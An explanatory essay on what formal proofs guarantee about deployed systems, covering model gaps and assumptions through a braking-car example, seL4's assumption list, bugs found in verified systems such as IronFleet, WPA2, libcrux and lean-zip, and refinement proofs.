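# Making a Formal Proof Count for the System That Actually Runs

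## What a proof about a model says about a running system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system behaves as its designers specified. Testing checks a system only on the inputs someone tries, whereas a proof covers every input. Because such proofs are long and tedious, a computer normally checks them. Researchers have proved properties of kernels (the innermost parts of operating systems), distributed systems, cryptographic libraries and processor designs in this way. The best-known result concerns seL4, a small kernel written in C.

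A formal proof is about a model, which is a mathematical description of a program, a machine or an environment. A model of a car may consist of a few equations of motion. A model of a C program defines what each statement does to the contents of memory. The specification is a formal statement of the property to prove, for instance that the car never reaches an obstacle. A proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. The trusted computing base is everything that has to be right for the result to count but that nobody has proved. It includes the specification, the proof checker and the model of the machine.

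The checker is probably the least worrying of these. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, conceded that a faulty checker could accept a bad proof, and that verifying the checker seems to start an endless regress. He answered that the checker is worth a great deal of human scrutiny because it is a single program with many users. Specifications are harder to understand. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a person-week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it.

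The same two researchers define a proof as a mechanised deductive argument about a formal model. They apply this definition even to proofs about compiled machine code, because a formal account of a processor's instructions still idealises the processor. Adding detail to the model never turns a theorem about it into a theorem about the physical processor, so something else has to connect the model to the hardware.

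For Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, that something is a set of assumptions. They study cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, and they state the connection as an implication:

(guarantee proved of the model) and (assumptions that hold for this model and this deployment) ⇒ (guarantee about the real system)

Each assumption must be a statement about the model and the deployment together that could be true or false. "The data in operation follow the same distribution as the training data" qualifies, but "the environment behaves reasonably" does not, because no observation could refute it. If an assumption is false, the system may still behave well, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect it to. The list of assumptions must also be complete, because if the engineers leave out a condition that the result needs,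 the system can fail even when every listed assumption holds.

### A car that must stop in time

Suppose a car is moving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. At least once every control period e, its controller chooses between accelerating at rate A and braking at rate B. When may the car accelerate?

The worst case is that it accelerates for the whole period and only then starts to brake. During the period the car covers e·v + A·e²/2 and reaches speed v + A·e. A car that brakes at rate B from speed u stops after u/B seconds, at an average speed of u/2, and so covers u²/(2B). The controller may therefore accelerate only if

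d ≥ e·v + A·e²/2 + (v + A·e)²/(2B).

Expanding the square gives v²/(2B) + (A/B)·e·v + (A/B)·A·e²/2. The last two terms are A/B times the distance covered during the period, so the condition becomes

d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(A·e²/2 + e·v).

To extend the argument from one period to a whole journey, the proof uses a property that every period preserves, d ≥ v²/(2B), which means that the car can still stop in the space it has. Suppose this holds at the start. If the controller brakes, the available distance and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the property still holds. If the controller accelerates, the condition above leaves room to stop from the new, higher speed, so the property holds in this case too. By induction, it holds after any number of periods, and the car never hits the obstacle.

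In the notation of Platzer, in *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, a set of lecture slides on controllers of this kind, such a theorem has the shape

start → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe.

The theorem is that if the starting condition holds, the safety property holds after any number of rounds, where each round runs the controller and then the physics (engineers call the physical part the "plant"). The theorem is strong because it covers every possible number of rounds, but the physics in it is a few equations that somebody wrote down.

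At v = 20 m/s, with A = 2 m/s², B = 6 m/s² and e = 0.1 s, the condition requires 36.0 m. If the road is wet and the real brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the same formula requires 53.0 m. The controller still calculates with 6 m/s², so it lets the car accelerate when it is 17 m too close to the obstacle. A car that accelerates for one more period at 36.0 m and then brakes as hard as it can will hit the obstacle at about 11.7 m/s, or 42 km/h. Braking immediately at 36.0 m would not prevent the collision either, since stopping from 20 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 50 m.

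The proof contains no mistake. It is a valid theorem about cars that brake at 6 m/s², and it does not protect this one.

### Where the model and the system part

The brakes belong to the environment, which is engineers' term for everything outside the computer that affects the outcome, including the road, tyres, sensors and obstacle. There are three other mismatches between the theorem and the moving car. First, the proof is about a control rule, but the car relies on code written to implement that rule, and the programmer may have made a mistake such as reversing a comparison. Second, the processor runs a compiled version of that code, and the compiler may have translated it wrongly. Third, the proof treats v and d as real numbers, but the processor rounds them, and its memory may not behave as the manual describes.

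Formal models of computers normally let a memory cell change only when the program writes to it. Row-hammer attacks change cells that the program never wrote to. As Murray and van Oorschot observe, such an attack on a verified system does not make its theorem false, because the theorem is about a model of memory in which this cannot happen. The Spectre attack, public since January 2018, similarly exploits behavior that a model can leave out. Suppose a few lines of C read an array only after checking that the index is within bounds. A proof could show that this code affects only certain parts of the processor's cache. But real processors guess the result of the check and start the read before the check has finished, which leaves traces elsewhere in the cache.

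A model can also contain errors that the device does not. In the late 1980s Avra Cohn worked on proofs about Viper, a microprocessor that Britain's Ministry of Defence had designed for uses such as nuclear plant control, and which sellers were already marketing as verified. Her paper *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* reports errors in two of the formal descriptions that did not appear in the manufactured chips, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. Cohn herself had swapped two line names when translating a diagram into logic. She deduced plausible-looking results from the faulty version and later found the mistake by chance. She concluded that nobody should call a device "verified" without naming the level of description at which the proof stops. Viper's proof was complete only down to a level at which its arithmetic unit was not examined.

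*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls all such mismatches the model gap, meaning the difference between the conditions that a verification effort represents or assumes and those of the real deployment. In one of the paper's examples, a proof that stored data survive a crash assumes that the disk writes data out when told to, but the actual disk doesn't. The gap can also appear later. A program that ran correctly may run out of memory after a driver update leaves less available.

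The model gap, the difference between the model and the running system, is separate from the requirement gap, the difference between the written specification and what the people responsible actually want. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, illustrates the requirement gap with a program that is given a number C and must produce A and B whose product is C. A program that always answers 1 and C provably meets this specification but is useless. Similarly, a car that never moves satisfies "never hit the obstacle". Someone holding a proof can address the two gaps separately, because better data about the brakes doesn't fix a bad specification, and even a specification that says exactly what everyone wants doesn't make the braking model accurate on a wet road.

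Krentsel and colleagues also describe an evaluation gap, which exists when a check passes a program that violates its specification on some run the model allows. Tests leave this gap open whenever they miss such a run. A sound proof closes it if the trusted computing base is correct. This is the only one of the three gaps that proof can close by itself.

### The argument that no proof reaches the machine

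On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's signals. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the warning, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, told this story to a 1985 symposium on accidental nuclear war. He thought a correctness proof would not have helped, because the designers would have written both the program and the specification in terms of the same model, which did not include the moon.

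Smith pictured the model as sitting between the program and the world. Logic has a precise theory of how programs and descriptions relate to the model, but none of how the model relates to the world, and Smith held that systems commonly fail because of a mismatch there. He wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", since a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. The same objection applies to simulation, because a simulator is also built from the model. Smith still saw some value in proofs, because writing one forces people to spell out the model, which often exposes bugs. But he considered a proof extra insurance on top of experience with the system in use.

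The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification* (1988), arguing that algorithms can be verified by deductive proof because they are logical structures, but programs cannot because they cause events in physical machines. We learn how physical things behave only from experience, which never gives us certainty. He therefore concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

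In a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues (1989) accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, saying that no one in the field had promised absolute guarantees about hardware. This was not quite fair, because Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had written in 1969 that pure deduction from a program's text could in principle reveal "all the consequences of executing it in any given environment" (quoted in Rapaport's 2012 *Can Programs Be Verified?*). McCarthy, also a critic of Fetzer's paper, said the goal of verification was to eliminate the testing of programs on cases. Fetzer denied having called verification useless. In his answer to Ardis and colleagues, he distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems and is never conclusive.

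Stated that way, the claim leaves little to dispute. The logician Jon Barwise pointed out that both camps accepted mathematical certainty about models and denied it about machines, but disagreed on how much the difference matters. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, his reply to the controversy, treats verification as applied mathematics, like calculating an area by integration. The theorem is about the mathematical object, and it applies to the physical one to the extent that the two match. Physics has the same limitation, so rejecting program proofs on these grounds would mean rejecting physics too. Paulson (2025) reaches much the same conclusion in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, which holds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks that proof makes testing unnecessary.

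This seems right, but it leaves open how well the model matches the system in a given case. Although Barwise defended verification, he trusted some models more than others. He thought models of programs and computers were better than most models in applied mathematics, because people built these things and know how they work. He thought models of the surroundings and the users were much worse, and noted that many of the "bugs" in released software are situations that its designers failed to anticipate. If he is right, the car's proof is more likely to fail because of a wrong model of the road than a wrong model of the processor.

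A proof also reduces what is left to check. Gerwin Klein, one of seL4's verifiers, told a general audience in 2009 that the proof's effect was to "take 7,500 lines of C code out of the equation", so that anyone trying to attack the proved properties would have to look among the assumptions. Murray and van Oorschot quote him to support the view that a proof concentrates the remaining doubt. Klein told Paulson that the seL4 team still tests code whose correctness the proof assumes, configurations the proof does not cover, timing and performance, and whether the verified interface is the one people intended.

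Because of the proof, nobody needs to test every combination of speed, distance and moment of decision to find out whether the car's rule is sound. A few physical questions remain, mainly whether the brakes deliver 6 m/s².

### Judging how strong the evidence is

Proofs, tests and measurements can all support a claim about the deployed car. We can compare them by asking which runs each one covers, under what conditions, and with what confidence.

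The braking proof covers every run that the model allows, of any length. It assumes that the car starts with room to stop, the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s², acceleration never exceeds 2 m/s², the controller decides at least once every 0.1 s, the obstacle stands still, and the code, compiler and arithmetic all carry out the rule as stated. We can be about as confident that the conclusion follows from these assumptions as we can be of anything, but confidence that the assumptions hold has to come from outside the proof.

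A thousand test stops on a dry track have nearly the opposite profile. They cover only a thousand runs, but they use the real brakes and the real compiled program, so they could reveal any of the four kinds of mismatch, as well as any that nobody listed. They support a statistical claim about further stops under similar conditions but provide almost no evidence about stops on ice. We also can't safely extend the results to untried cases within the computer. Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

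Neither kind of evidence answers all three questions well, but engineers can use them together. If they record the deceleration in each of the same thousand stops, they can check the assumption on which the proof most depends. If braking falls below 6 m/s² in one stop out of a thousand, the proof still covers the other 999, as long as its remaining conditions hold there. It doesn't cover the one weak stop, so the car needs some other defence, such as a monitor that detects weak braking while there is still room to stop.

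## Listing the assumptions and learning which ones fail

The braking proof has about half a dozen assumptions, and most of them are visible in the formula. A proof about an operating system has many more, including some its authors never noticed making. An engineer who wants the full list can search six places: the specification, the points where verified code meets unverified code, the tools that check the proof and build the program, the machine, the environment, and the system's initial state.

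An assumption has to be refutable, so the engineer rewrites any vague item. "The brakes are good" becomes "full braking gives at least 6 m/s² on every surface where the car will drive", which a single full-braking stop below 6 m/s² on wet tarmac would refute. "The car starts in a safe state" becomes "when the controller takes over, d ≥ v²/(2B)". A driver who switches the controller on at 20 m/s with 30 m to go violates this assumption, because stopping at 6 m/s² takes 33.3 m.

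Rewriting an item can also reveal a design mistake. "The distance sensor is accurate" might become "the measured distance exceeds the true distance by at most 0.5 m". The proof treats d as the true distance, so a sensor that meets this requirement can still let the car accelerate when the true distance is up to 0.5 m shorter than the rule requires. The controller has to subtract 0.5 m from every reading before it applies the rule.

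Lists of assumptions matter more now that AI systems write proofs in bulk. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) recalls that people used to assume a "verified" kernel had worthwhile properties because its developers' reputations depended on it. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they have proved and what they still trust.

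### The assumptions behind seL4

The developers of the seL4 kernel list the assumptions behind their proofs in *What the Proofs Assume*. The main ones appear below, each with an observation that would contradict it.

| Assumption | What would contradict it |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of hand-written ARM assembly, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct | An entry routine that fails to save a register |
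| About 1,200 lines of boot code put the kernel into the initial state from which the proof starts | A memory dump after boot that differs from that state |
| The processor's caches and address-translation buffers have no effect on what the kernel does | The kernel reads an out-of-date value |
| No device besides the processor writes to memory directly, or any that does behaves properly | A network card that overwrites part of the kernel |
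| The hardware works as modelled and runs within its operating conditions | A memory cell that changes without a write |
| The model includes every channel through which secrets could leak (needed only for the confidentiality proof) | A program that infers a secret from how long an operation takes |
| Isabelle/HOL, the software that checks the proof, checks it correctly | A second checker that rejects the proof |

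The developers know that the assumption about leaks is false, because their model leaves out timing. The confidentiality theorem therefore covers only the channels in the model. The proof that the kernel meets its specification doesn't depend on this assumption. A list of assumptions is more useful if it also records which conclusions depend on each one.

Whoever builds a product on the kernel has to check the assumption about devices, because the seL4 team can't know which network card the product will contain, and must also check the configuration. The seL4 project warns that some properties hold only on some platforms and with some settings, and that users may expect things of the kernel that no proof covers.

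The proof software enforces the completeness of the list of assumptions for the kernel's C code, but not for the hardware. According to *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the project's forum, the team lists the kernel's entry points by hand, and the proof then fails unless every function those entry points call has either a proof or an explicit assumption. The hardware assumptions include some about virtual memory, which translates the addresses a program uses into physical ones and can change how the kernel reads its own data. The team proved that the kernel meets the conditions under which this causes no trouble, but had to work out those conditions by hand. The team acknowledges in its published list that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

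### What researchers state and what they leave out

The seL4 team is unusually thorough in listing its assumptions. To see what others list, Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on cyber-physical systems from 2014 to 2024. Of these, 43 were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about runtime assurance, which means checking and correcting a system while it operates. In each paper they marked every guarantee and every condition it depended on, whether or not the paper used the word "assume". After they discarded statements that nothing could refute, 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions remained.

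They then gave each assumption one or more of 14 tags, such as "timing" or "sensing", and revised the tags until new papers fitted without further changes. They coded a sample of 10–20% twice to check consistency. Of the 637 tags assigned, 53.8% were about modelling, 19.0% about external constraints such as the surroundings and possible faults, and 18.7% about physical matters such as the limits of motors and brakes. Only 8.5% were about sensing and perception. The most common tag, at 35.5%, was for the mathematical form that the papers' authors chose to make their analysis possible.

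Only a small share of the assumptions concerned sensing and perception, which is odd because safety was the most common kind of guarantee and a controller can't avoid an obstacle that it doesn't detect. Perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance guarantees. When a system contained a neural network, papers rarely stated any property of the network and usually treated it as just another function. Many safety guarantees also held only from certain starting states.

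Li and colleagues point to a better example, a 2021 paper by Yang and Ozay. It proves that a system is safe as long as at most k of any m consecutive measurements go missing, a condition an engineer can check against a log file.

These percentages measure what authors write, not which assumptions fail. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their broad abstraction tag may include assumptions about sensing or timing, and that page limits may explain some omissions. Still, someone who inherits a proof about a robot or a car should probably look first for unstated assumptions about its sensors.

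### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Learning which assumptions fail requires looking for bugs in systems that already have proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues did this for IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). In all three systems, several servers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent. The researchers read the code and specifications, and checked whether a bug found in one system also occurred in the others. They also ran the servers under a fuzzer, a program that automatically creates awkward conditions. It duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and returned spurious errors.

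They searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in the protocols, although they looked specifically for them. They found 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven involved the interface code, a thin unverified layer that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, and nine of those made servers crash or hang. Three other bugs were in the verification tools and two were in the specifications.

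One of the others broke the property that Chapar's developers had proved. Chapar is supposed to provide causal consistency, which means that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. Suppose client A stores "NA" under *key* and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads "Request" and responds by storing "Reply" under *key-effect*. If client C, which uses a third server, reads "Reply", it should not afterwards find the old "NA" under *key*.

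But suppose the network delivers A's first update to the third server twice, and the second copy arrives late. Before a server applies an update, it checks that it has already applied every update on which this one depends. The late copy passes this check, since the server applied those updates long ago. The server then applies A's update again, "NA" overwrites "Request", and client C sees the reply without the request.

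The algorithm was designed for a reliable network, but Chapar's interface code sends updates by UDP, an internet protocol that may lose, duplicate or reorder packets. Someone could have found this mismatch without a test by writing down the assumption "the network delivers each update exactly once" and comparing it with a description of UDP.

Verdi had a similar problem receiving requests from clients. Its server receives them over TCP, which delivers bytes reliably and in order but doesn't preserve the boundaries between messages. The server read from the socket once and treated the result as a complete request. If only the first part had arrived, the server crashed trying to decode it. The fix is to keep reading until the request is complete. Short requests on a fast network usually arrive in one piece, so ordinary testing could easily miss this bug.

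Another crash in Verdi shows that even verified code can bring a server down. When a Verdi server falls behind, another server lists the log entries that the first one missed, using a function that a tool generated from verified source. The function calls itself once for each entry, and it ran out of stack memory when a server had missed more than 500,000 requests. The proof covered which entries the function returns, but not how much memory it needs.

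The bugs in the tools were worse in one way, because they could make the proof worthless without anyone noticing. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message. If the prover crashed, a later message reported it, so the build tool missed the crash and reported success for any program, even one that asserted something false. The prover in IronFleet's package did crash, because the package combined a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

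Fonseca and colleagues tested a specification by deliberately damaging the program and checking whether it still passed verification. They changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer recognised duplicate requests, and it still passed. The developers replied that they had known about this and that their definition of correct behaviour didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once, and they added a comment to the code saying so. *MutDafny* (2025) builds on the same idea with a tool that alters programs automatically, and tests it on 118,458 pairs of original and altered programs.

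The developers of the three systems confirmed all the problems that Fonseca and colleagues reported, though IronFleet's developers did not accept that the missing requirement was a bug. The researchers assembled their tests into a kit that detects 13 of the 16 problems. It misses the stack overflow, a client check that could never fail, and a verifier that reported success after a user interrupted it.

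The researchers counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. They warn against a direct comparison, since those systems are much larger and have many more users. Their explanation for the difference is still plausible. One programming mistake is enough to make an ordinary program go wrong, but a verified part goes wrong only if a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, hides the first.

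### A Wi-Fi handshake with a proof

A repeated message also caused trouble in WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017. That year Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on its handshake, in which a device and an access point agree on an encryption key. Researchers had formally proved the handshake secure, and the cryptographer Matthew Green asked in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) how the attack had gone undetected.

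The handshake has four messages. When the device receives message three, it installs the new key, sets a packet counter to its starting value, and then confirms with message four. The cipher is safe only if it never uses the same key with the same counter value twice. If an attacker blocks message four, the access point sends message three again, and the device reinstalls the key and resets the counter. It then encrypts new data with counter values it has already used with that key, which allows the attacker to decrypt traffic.

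The handshake and the encryption each had a proof, but no proof covered the two together, and the model of the handshake left out repeated messages. The unstated assumption was that the handshake passes each key to the encryption code only once. The standard has the access point repeat message three, so a careful reader could have found that this assumption was false without attempting an attack.

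Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, but in 2018 they found new variants of the attack that got around them. Other researchers later built a formal model of WPA2 that includes the handshake, the repetitions and the encryption. The attacks appear in this model, and the researchers used it to prove that some of the improved countermeasures stop them.

### Bug reports from 2026

Verification has since moved from research prototypes into software that people use. The company Cryspen publishes libcrux, a cryptographic library that combines verified and unverified code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order mistake that caused decryption failures in the Signal messenger. The other four were in specifications and proofs.

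Cryspen's chief research scientist replied in February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He acknowledged two bugs in libcrux, both in unverified parts. He had introduced one of them himself, in fallback code that never ran on the test machines. He said nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He also reported that in nine years of HACL*, an older library, the developers had twice found errors in the specifications, while users more often found bugs in the unverified code around the verified core.

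Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, answered the same day with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs". The paper reports three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on keys that is designed to withstand quantum computers. In one specification, decompressing zero at one setting gives 832 instead of zero. Another error was a lemma (an intermediate step in a proof) that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095, all fit into a single bit.

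The program computed the right values in all three cases, so these errors harmed no user. But a proof can't succeed when the program is right and the specification is wrong, so the verifier should have reported the errors. It didn't because Cryspen's default build settings made it accept the modules in question without checking them, although the company's documentation listed at least one of them as fully verified. Bhargavan's statement about the running code may well be true, but the proofs for those modules were not evidence for it.

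Symbolic Software has a commercial interest in these findings, since it sells audits and released a competitor to hpke-rs in May 2026. However, anyone can check the wrong constant in the public source code. Cryspen also fixed several of the reported bugs, and its advisory, reproduced in the GCVE vulnerability database, credits Kobeissi with reporting two of them. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) reports that the firm had counted sixteen vulnerabilities across six projects by April.

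Verified code held up better in a case from the same spring. AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression program, in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Kiran Gopinathan had an AI agent attack the program over a weekend, after removing the proofs and documentation so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* gives the results of about 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own Lean code, but it found two other bugs.

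The part of lean-zip that reads archive files had no proofs. It accepted whatever size a file's header gave, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of exabytes could crash the program by exhausting its memory. The main theorem couldn't have prevented this, because it covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker can write any file.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the unverified C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. On a 64-bit machine, sums wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes reserves only 23, and the data then overwrite the memory beyond those 23 bytes. When Gopinathan wrote, the bug affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending.

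In July 2026 the fault was in Lean's proof checker itself. Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. The checker had failed to examine one part of certain definitions, which made it possible to prove a false statement. Lean's chief architect explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that a slightly outdated version of an independent checker also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report.

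de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, announced in October that Lean now comes with four additional checkers. One of them has a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, though that proof still relies on Lean's compiler and runtime. A checker with many users is still one of the safer items on the list. But those users mostly submit honest proofs, which rarely touch its weak points. An AI system that tries many ways to get a proof accepted is more likely to hit one.

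### Which assumptions to check first

These cases are a limited guide to verified systems in general. Fonseca and colleagues examined three research prototypes, and nobody knows how many bugs they missed. They also excluded the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware from their search, so their finding that bugs cluster at the interfaces partly reflects where they looked. None of the studies measured how often a deployed system runs into the bugs. None of these programs controls a vehicle, so we can't use them to estimate how often braking models fail.

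Even so, they suggest starting with checks that are cheap and have exposed real failures:

1. Make sure that the proofs ran. Search the build settings for modules that the verifier skips, and give it a false claim to see whether it objects. This takes minutes, and both IronFleet and libcrux would have failed.
2. For each interface, compare what the verified code expects with the documentation of whatever is on the other side. Then test the interface with duplicated packets, partial reads, failed disk writes and oversized inputs.
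3. Damage the program on purpose and see whether the proof fails. If it doesn't, the specification may be missing a requirement.
4. Compare the deployed system with the one in the proof, including its platform, settings, attached devices and initial state.
5. Measure the physical assumptions, such as braking and sensor error, under the conditions in which the system will operate.
6. Leave the processor and the core of the proof checker until last. If the proof comes from an AI system or an untrusted author, though, run it through a second, up-to-date checker at the start.

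For the car, the measurements should begin on the first day, alongside the quicker checks. They take the longest, and an error in the braking figure could cause a collision even if everything inside the computer is correct.

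## Proving that the code refines the model

One assumption on the car's list is that the program carries out the control rule. The rule and the program's text are both formal objects, so an engineer can prove this instead of assuming it.

The theorem is that the program refines the model, meaning that the model allows every behaviour of the program. A behaviour, or trace, is a sequence of events visible from outside, such as inputs and outputs. Most models allow several behaviours in the same situation. For example, the control rule sometimes permits the car to accelerate but never requires it to. At 20 m/s the rule permits acceleration at 36.0 m or more, so a cautious program that accelerates only at 40 m or more refines it. A program with a reversed comparison does not, because it accelerates at 30 m, where the rule allows only braking.

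If every trace of the model is safe, every trace of a program that refines it is safe too, since the program's traces are a subset of the model's.

### Forward simulation

A program that runs indefinitely has infinitely many traces, so nobody can compare them one at a time. Forward simulation reduces the problem to single steps. The person doing the proof chooses a relation R, which says which states of the program represent which states of the model, and then proves two things:

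1. R links every initial state of the program to an initial state of the model.
2. Whenever R links a program state c to a model state a, and the program can step from c to c′, the model can move from a to some a′ with the same visible events, and R links c′ to a′.

By induction, every run of the program, however long, corresponds to a run of the model. A program step with no visible effect, such as copying a variable, may correspond to no model step, and other program steps may correspond to several.

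Suppose the model is a set S of numbers, and the program stores the numbers in an array. Both start empty.

| Operation | Model | Program |
|---|---|---|
| add x | S becomes S ∪ {x} | Write x at the end of the array |
| remove x | S becomes S \ {x} | Delete the first copy of x, if there is one |
| contains x | Return "yes" if x is in S | Return "yes" if x occurs in the array |

The natural choice for R is S = elems(a), where elems(a) is the set of numbers that occur in the array a. R holds at the start because an empty array contains no numbers. "Contains" gives the same result in the model and the code, and changes neither S nor a. "Add" preserves R, even if x is already in the array, because writing x at the end of a turns elems(a) into elems(a) ∪ {x}.

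For "remove", the proof needs

elems(a without its first x) = elems(a) \ {x}.

This is false for a = [5, 5]. After "remove 5" the array is [5], but the model's set is empty, so R no longer holds. A user can observe the fault by adding 5 twice, removing it once and checking whether the collection contains 5. The program returns "yes", which the model doesn't allow.

One repair is to make "remove" delete every copy of x. The equation then holds for all arrays, and R can stay as it is.

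The other repair is to make "add" do nothing if x is already in the array. This fixes the program, but the proof of "remove" still fails because R permits the state [5, 5], even though the program can no longer reach it. R needs a second condition, that no number occurs twice in the array. The empty array satisfies this condition, and the new "add" and the old "remove" both preserve it. The proof of "remove" now succeeds, because the array holds at most one copy of x and deleting the first copy leaves none. A condition that every step preserves is called an invariant. When a proof obligation fails, the cause may be a bug in the program or a missing invariant, and someone has to work out which.

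The example also assumes an array that never fills up. If the real array holds 100 numbers, the program has to reject the 101st, which the model never does. To complete the proof, the engineer has to change the model so that "add" may report that there is no room, which also tells users of the specification about the limit.

### The seL4 chain

The proof of the seL4 kernel uses forward simulation on a much larger scale. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes three layers. The abstract specification describes what each system call does. For scheduling, it requires only that the kernel pick some runnable thread or the idle thread. The executable specification describes how the kernel does this, which is by searching queues in order of priority. A tool generated this specification in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL from a 5,700-line prototype written in Haskell. The bottom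 layer is the C code, written by hand for speed. It has 8,700 lines, including the unproved boot code.

The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code refines the abstract specification. The executable specification does not appear in the final theorem, so a mistake in translating the Haskell could have made the proof harder but not made its conclusion false. A mistake in reading the C code into Isabelle would be much more serious, because the theorem would then be about a different program.

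The proof took 200,000 lines of Isabelle and about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 person-years to design and write the kernel. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that each line of C required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work. About nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Of the remaining eleven, the first refinement took eight and the second less than three.

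Invariants like the one about duplicates took 80% of the effort in the first refinement, and the whole proof has more than 150 of them. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. The team had to prove that every kernel operation preserves each invariant, including operations that seem unrelated to it. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving a similar kernel would take about six person-years the next time.

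### IronFleet and systems of many machines

When several machines cooperate, their steps overlap in time, and a proof that considered every possible order of low-level events would be unmanageable. *IronFleet*, by Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, therefore puts a layer between the specification and the code, and explains it with the example of a lock that only one machine may hold at a time.

The specification's state is a list of the machines that have held the lock, in order, and its only step is to add a machine to the list. In the protocol layer, each machine records whether it holds the lock and passes it on by sending a message. The proof that the protocol refines the specification relies on the invariant that either exactly one machine holds the lock or exactly one message carrying it is in transit. The bottom layer is the program for each machine, which has to pack the message into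 the bytes of a network packet and use 64-bit numbers where the protocol has unlimited ones. A second proof shows that this program refines the protocol.

Both proofs treat each machine's step as instantaneous, but machine A may be halfway through a step when machine B starts one. If A sends a packet just before B receives an unrelated one, swapping the two events makes no difference to either machine. Swaps like this can bring all the events of a step together, provided the step does all its receiving before any of its sending. The verifier checks that the program meets this condition, but the argument that the condition is sufficient has been made only on paper.

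Developing the method and building two systems with it took about 3.7 person-years. The systems have 5,114 lines of program code and 39,253 lines of proof, but their main specifications are only 85 and 34 lines long, short enough for a sceptic to read. The verified parts of both systems worked the first time the team ran them. Fonseca and colleagues later found bugs, but these were outside the protocols.

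### Properties that refinement can lose

Refinement preserves safety properties, which are properties whose violation can be found by checking one trace at a time for the moment when something bad happens. Examples are "the car never reaches the obstacle" and "the queue never exceeds its capacity".

Refinement may not preserve confidentiality. Let h be a secret bit and l a bit that anyone can read, and suppose a model allows l to be set to either 0 or 1. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) points out that the program l := h is a valid refinement of this model, since the model allows l to take either value of h. Yet anyone who reads l learns the secret. Detecting the leak requires comparing traces with different values of h.

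The words "0 or 1" cause the problem. The modeler may have meant that an observer can't predict the choice, but refinement lets the programmer make it. If the model sets l by tossing a fair coin, and the definition of refinement accounts for probabilities, l := h is no longer a refinement. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) explains that this "refinement paradox" arises because refinement constrains a program's result, whereas confidentiality constrains how the program arrives at it.

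*Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a more realistic case. An operating system lets thread A send messages to thread B but forbids any flow of information from B to A. If "send" returns an error when B's queue is full, B can signal to A by emptying its queue or leaving it full. A simulation relation that compares only queue contents and ignores the error code accepts this program. Sun and colleagues therefore also require that if a program step changes what a thread can observe, the matching model step must do so too, and that the security policy must treat both steps alike. They applied the method to the multicore version of ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems, and found two leaks that researchers had already reported in the single-core version.

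An ordinary refinement proof also doesn't cover timing unless the visible events include times. The car's program could follow the control rule exactly but take 0.3 s to make each decision, when the braking proof requires a decision every 0.1 s.

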